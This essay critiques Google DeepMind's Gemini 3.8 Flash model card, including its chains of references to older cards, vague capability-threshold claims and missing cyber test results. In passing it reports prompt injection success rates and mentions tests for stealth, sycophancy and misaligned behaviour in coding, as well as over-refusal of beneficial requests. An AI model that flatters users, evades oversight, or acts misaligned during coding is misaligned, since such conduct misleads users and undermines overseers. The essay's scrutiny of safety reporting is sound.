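The same gain may therefore matter more in some domains than in others. 3.7 Flash was below the alert thresholds for manipulation and machine-learning R&D, so a small improvement there was unlikely to take 3.8 Flash past a CCL. 3.7 Flash was closer to the CCLs for CBRN and cyber, so a reader needs to know that any gain in these two domains was very small to infer that 3.8 Flash is still below them. "No material increase" is too vague to establish that.

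The card also doesn't report whether 3.8 Flash reached any alert threshold. If it is at least as capable as 3.7 Flash in CBRN and cyber, it should have reached the alert thresholds in both domains, but readers have to infer this from the older card.

Google handled the same situation differently earlier in the year. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) also relied on an earlier model's assessment, but added that previous Gemini 3 models had reached the cyber alert threshold. Google therefore ran additional cyber tests and found 3.5 Flash below the CCL. The 3.6 Flash card includes the same statement about its own model, but the 3.8 Flash card does not, even though 3.8 Flash's predecessor had reached the cyber threshold and Google had included cybersecurity in the new model's training.

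Google could reply that the baseline is much better than it was for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, because 3.8 Flash is built directly on a fully assessed model released only three weeks earlier. A recent result for 3.7 Flash may also have made a separate cyber test seem unnecessary. This is reasonable, but gains can be large even over a short interval. DeepSWE scores rose by almost 17 points in the 23 days between the releases of 3.6 and 3.7 Flash.

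Google may also have run lighter tests without reporting them. It refers to "our assessments" of 3.8 Flash, and the Framework mentions automated benchmarks as a way to confirm that a later version remains below the T/CCLs. If Google ran its cyber benchmarks on both models and found no real change, the second step would be well supported. The card could have said so in one sentence, as in May and July.

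A third reply is that Google released 3.8 Flash with safeguards against CBRN and cyber misuse. Good safeguards would reduce the risk to the public even if Google had underestimated the model. But they don't support the claim about T/CCLs, since those levels describe a model without mitigations. The card also doesn't include a test of how well the safeguards work. Google published a result for prompt injection attacks, which succeeded 5.5% of the time against 3.8 Flash and 9.2% against 3.7 Flash, according to Zeeb. That result doesn't measure what a malicious user could get from the model.

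Even with fuller test results, deciding whether 3.8 Flash had reached a level would require judgement, because Google defines the levels loosely. The stealth and situational awareness TCL depends on the words "enough" and "significantly", and the acceleration CCL on "substantially". The Framework attaches no test score or growth rate to these words, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same results.

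## How the card relies on earlier model cards

The 3.8 Flash card refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for architecture, training data, hardware and safety policies. For these, the 3.7 Flash card only refers them to the 3.6 Flash card, which refers them to an older one. A reader has to open six cards to find out what Google trained 3.8 Flash on.

### Training data, policies and hardware

The references lead from the 3.8 Flash card back through the cards for 3.7, 3.6 and 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The table shows the card where the references for each subject end.

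| Subject | Card with the information | References to follow from the 3.8 Flash card |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5 |
| Training data and processing | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |
| Safety policies and evaluation approach | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |
| Acceptable usage | Gemini 3 Pro | 5 |
| Hardware and software | Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | 4 |

The chain ends at 3 Pro, because Google DeepMind states that it did not make that model by modifying an earlier one. The 3 Pro card describes the types and origins of the training data, but not the amounts, proportions or names of any datasets. For pre-training, the first stage, Google used web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. For post-training, it used examples of instructions, data on human preferences, and data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. The data came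 from public datasets, web crawling, commercial licences, users of Google's products, Google's own business and staff, and AI models that generated synthetic data. Google says it removed duplicates, followed websites' instructions to crawlers, and filtered the data for safety and quality.

This description can't fully cover 3.8 Flash. Google published it in November 2025 for a model with a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, whereas the cutoff for 3.8 Flash is March 2026. Google must have added newer data, including some from after November 2025. The broad categories may well still apply, but no card in the chain describes the additions.

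Google DeepMind probably added the new data between 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The 3.5 Flash card gives no cutoff, and its references lead back to a cutoff of January 2025. In July, Google DeepMind gave March 2026 as the cutoff for 3.6 Flash without qualification, but referred to the 3.5 Flash card for training data. The warning that knowledge in some domains may stop at January 2025 first appeared in the 3.7 Flash card, and it's unclear whether the warning also applies to 3.6 Flash.

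A model card can disclose additional data in one sentence. In its card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robotics model built on 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind (2026) says it used the Gemini 3.5 training datasets plus further datasets of "embodied reasoning tasks". For more detail, it refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card, which doesn't describe the data.

The references work better for safety policies, which don't need to change with every model, than for the evaluation approach. For 3 Pro, Google lists automated and human evaluations throughout training, human red teaming, automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release. The 3.8 Flash card has results only from automated evaluations and human red teaming, so the reader has to assume that Google also did the automated red teaming and the reviews in the three weeks after 3.7 Flash.

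For hardware, the chain of references is one card shorter. Google DeepMind trained 3 Flash on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units, using the software JAX and ML Pathways. It doesn't give the number of chips, the training time or the energy used. On sustainability, it says only that the chips' efficiency is in line with Google's commitment to operate sustainably.

### Which model Google tested for severe risks

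For its frontier safety findings, Google instead assesses one model in full, relies on that result for some later releases, and then assesses a newer model.

| Model | Card date | Assessment Google relied on | Google's reason | Extra cyber tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 Flash is less capable | No |
| 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the relevant abilities | Yes |
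| 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No material increase in the relevant abilities | Yes |
| 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own | Full assessment | Not applicable |
| 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | No material increase in the relevant abilities | No |

Google's argument was strongest for 3 Flash because it was less capable than a model that was below every CCL, so it should be below them too. Google couldn't use this argument for the later models, which beat their baselines on many benchmarks.

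Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the general approach, called a "safety buffer". If a frontier model hasn't reached the alert threshold for a CCL, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of testing won't reach the CCL. The buffer therefore doesn't cover 3.8 Flash for CBRN or cyber, because 3.7 Flash had already reached the alert thresholds in both.

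In the cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash, Google justified its choice of baseline by calling 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" at the time of publication. The claim was plausible in May. Google DeepMind's table from that month showed 3.5 Flash ahead of 3.1 Pro on most benchmarks but behind on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of academic questions, and on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The claim was harder to defend by July, because 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on all ten benchmark results in its card. However, Google chose those benchmarks, and several test the coding and agent work that Flash is built for, so 3.1 Pro may still have been stronger elsewhere.

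The old baseline also predated the TCLs, which Google introduced in April 2026, two months after it assessed 3.1 Pro. The cards for 3.5 and 3.6 Flash therefore conclude only that the models are unlikely to reach a CCL. The full assessment of 3.7 Flash covered TCLs, so 3.8 Flash has a newer and more complete baseline than 3.5 or 3.6 Flash had.

Google doesn't use a fixed baseline for the automated content safety scores, so small losses could add up without any card showing the total. But since 3.5 Flash, its red teamers have compared every new Flash model with 3.1 Pro when looking for problems outside the formal policies. If Google also published the automated scores relative to 3.1 Pro, readers could follow changes across releases.

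### Edited pages and carried-over text

The 3.8 Flash card depends on the 3.7 Flash card, so an edit to the older card can change the documentation of both models. Between 15 August and 3 September 2026, Google DeepMind edited the 3.7 Flash card to add the link to the FSF report and to include video understanding in the model's description and intended uses. The benchmark and safety results stayed the same.

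These edits were helpful, but Google left the publication date as "August 2026" and added no note about the changes. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the index of all its cards, still listed the "published or updated" date as 13 August. A reader who wants to cite the card therefore needs to save a copy. If Google takes the page down now that it has deprecated 3.7 Flash, readers won't be able to follow the 3.8 Flash card's references to it.

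Google also reuses text that no longer fits. The line on acceptable usage that names 3.7 Flash is one example, and earlier cards have others. The training data entry in the 3 Flash card mentions Gemini 3 Pro Image, a different model. In the 3.1 Pro card, a footnote gives Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline for tone, but the column heading gives 3 Pro. These mistakes are minor, but they show that Google doesn't always check reused text against the new model.

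Reuse matters more when the text describes a result. Google uses the same wording in seven cards, from 3 Pro to 3.8 Flash, to say that the losses were mostly false positives or not egregious, although the multilingual loss was 0.11 percentage points in the 3.1 Pro card and 5.4 in the 3.8 Flash card. Up to 3.5 Flash, Google also labeled individual losses in the table as "non-egregious". It dropped these labels with 3.6 Flash, so the 5.4-point loss has no label.

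The 3.8 Flash card also omits the "Risks and Mitigations" section. In the 3.6 Flash card, that section says that Google strengthened its CBRN and cyber safeguards and trained the model to refuse fewer beneficial requests. It then refers to the 3.1 Pro card, which refers to the 3 Pro card. The 3 Pro card lists mitigations such as filtering the training data, and names jailbreaks and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations" as the two main risks.

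The cards for 3.7 and 3.8 Flash don't have this heading. In the 3.7 Flash card, Google DeepMind moved a sentence about updated CBRN and cyber safeguards to the end of the frontier section. The 3.8 Flash card has only the general sentence about jailbreaks and strengthened mitigations. The missing section makes the risks harder to find, because a reader can reach the 3 Pro list only by following references on other subjects. It isn't evidence that Google removed any safeguards, and Google's launch post describes both CBRN and cyber safeguards.

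### The rules for modified models

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires frontier AI developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They can publish all of this in a model card. Large developers must also explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, since the law doesn't set a test. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Google doesn't publish how much computing it uses to train its Flash models.

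The wording of FSF 3.1 is close to that of the law. For later versions of a model, Google DeepMind says it determines "whether a substantial modification has been made" and whether it needs to do another full assessment. It then gives the two conditions about new capabilities and their effect on risk, but doesn't make clear whether they define a substantial modification or apply only to the need for a full assessment. If they define a substantial modification, Google's view that 3.8 Flash has no material increase in the relevant abilities would probably mean that the model isn't substantially modified.

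The second condition resembles a rule in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which is voluntary, dates from July 2025 and was signed by Google. The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to update a model's risk report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. The report goes to the EU's AI Office and doesn't have to be published in full. Google uses almost the same words in the Framework, so it probably wrote its rule with the Code in mind, though it doesn't cite the Code there.

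In November 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that it would carry out a further risk assessment if a later version had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. It has since added a condition about risk, which gives it more room to rely on an older assessment.

The Framework's section on disclosures contains no commitment to publish test results for each version. In it, Google says it aims to share information with governments if a model has reached a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. It may also consider telling other outside organisations.

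For EU purposes, Google has documented its Gemma 4 models differently. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole family and refers to the individual cards for details of later models. The summary includes a version number and the date of its last update. Adding these to the Flash cards would help their readers too.

### Criticism and defence of short cards

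The strongest practical argument for incremental cards is speed, because a short card on release day is more useful to a developer choosing a model than a long one several weeks later. Google published the 3.8 Flash card on the day it released the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a card, and that critics considered this a violation of commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit.

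Incremental cards also avoid repetition. If Google trains two models on nearly the same data, a second full description makes the document longer without adding much. Omitting it gives staff more time to test what has changed and lets readers who know the previous model find the differences quickly. But this only works if the card describes the changes, and the 3.8 Flash card has no information about the added cybersecurity training.

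When Google did publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called it "meager". According to Fortune, a Google spokesperson replied that the company would release a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston warned that Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

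Bankston's concern has proved partly right. Google has published a card with its own content safety scores for every Flash model since then, and it assessed 3.7 Flash in full even though the Gemini 3 family already had a frontier report. But on 23 November, Google's index had no entry for 3.8 Flash Cyber, the kind of version Bankston mentioned.

The lack of absolute values also predates this card. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that Google didn't report absolute numbers for its tests of 2.5 Pro against its usage policies. An overall failure rate wouldn't show anyone how to cause a failure, so security is a poor reason to withhold it. Security may be a reason to withhold some detailed rates, which could help attackers see where a model is weak.

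Google could keep its cards short without making readers go through five others. For the previous generation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) refers readers who want more detail to a single technical report on the 2.5 series. The 3 Pro card could serve the same purpose for Gemini 3, since Google wrote that it contained more information about the whole family than earlier cards had. A direct link to that card, with a short list of changes since November 2025, would replace most of the chain of references.

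### A rival's card and the cards for Gemini 4

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows how another developer documented an update within a model generation. xAI tested Grok 4.20 itself for malicious use and loss of control, and assessed its dangerous abilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the card describes the method and the results. xAI also names several of the languages the model supports and explains that it ran most tests with a single agent, although the model can also run as several agents working together. The comparison with 3.8 Flash is imperfect because version numbers don't measure how much a model has changed. Still, it shows that a developer can include tests of the updated model in its card.

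Google stopped relying on earlier cards with Gemini 4 Argon, whose card is dated 13 October 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes a 14-page card that covers the training data, hardware and safety policies directly. The policies are largely the same as before, which suggests that referring to older cards for them did little harm. Argon has the same knowledge cutoff as 3.8 Flash, March 2026.

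A separate 217-page safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), accompanies the card. It devotes about 12 pages to CBRN and seven to cybersecurity, with further sections on outside testing and on how well the safeguards resist attack. The 3.8 Flash card covers all four risk domains in one paragraph. Argon needed more explanation because Google could not rule out that the model, without mitigations, was approaching the CCLs for cyber and biological risks. Mowshowitz approves of combining a short card with a long report.

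He still found many scores in the longer report impossible to interpret, and he accuses Google of switching the comparison between 3.8 Flash and 3.1 Pro so that Argon always comes out ahead. He thinks the clearest case is the test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Google could answer this criticism by reporting every test against both models.

Google's announcements for later Gemini 4 models again rely partly on comparisons. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google reported that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon and triggered almost 80% fewer alerts about serious misaligned behaviour during coding work. Google also gave some absolute results, including a prompt injection test in which no attacks succeeded against Carbon and 0.7% succeeded against Argon.

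Google next compared Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, with Carbon. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports Google's claim that Neon keeps "Carbon-level protections" against severe misuse. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index had no card for Carbon or for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the successor to 3.8 Flash, though Google may have published their safety documentation elsewhere.
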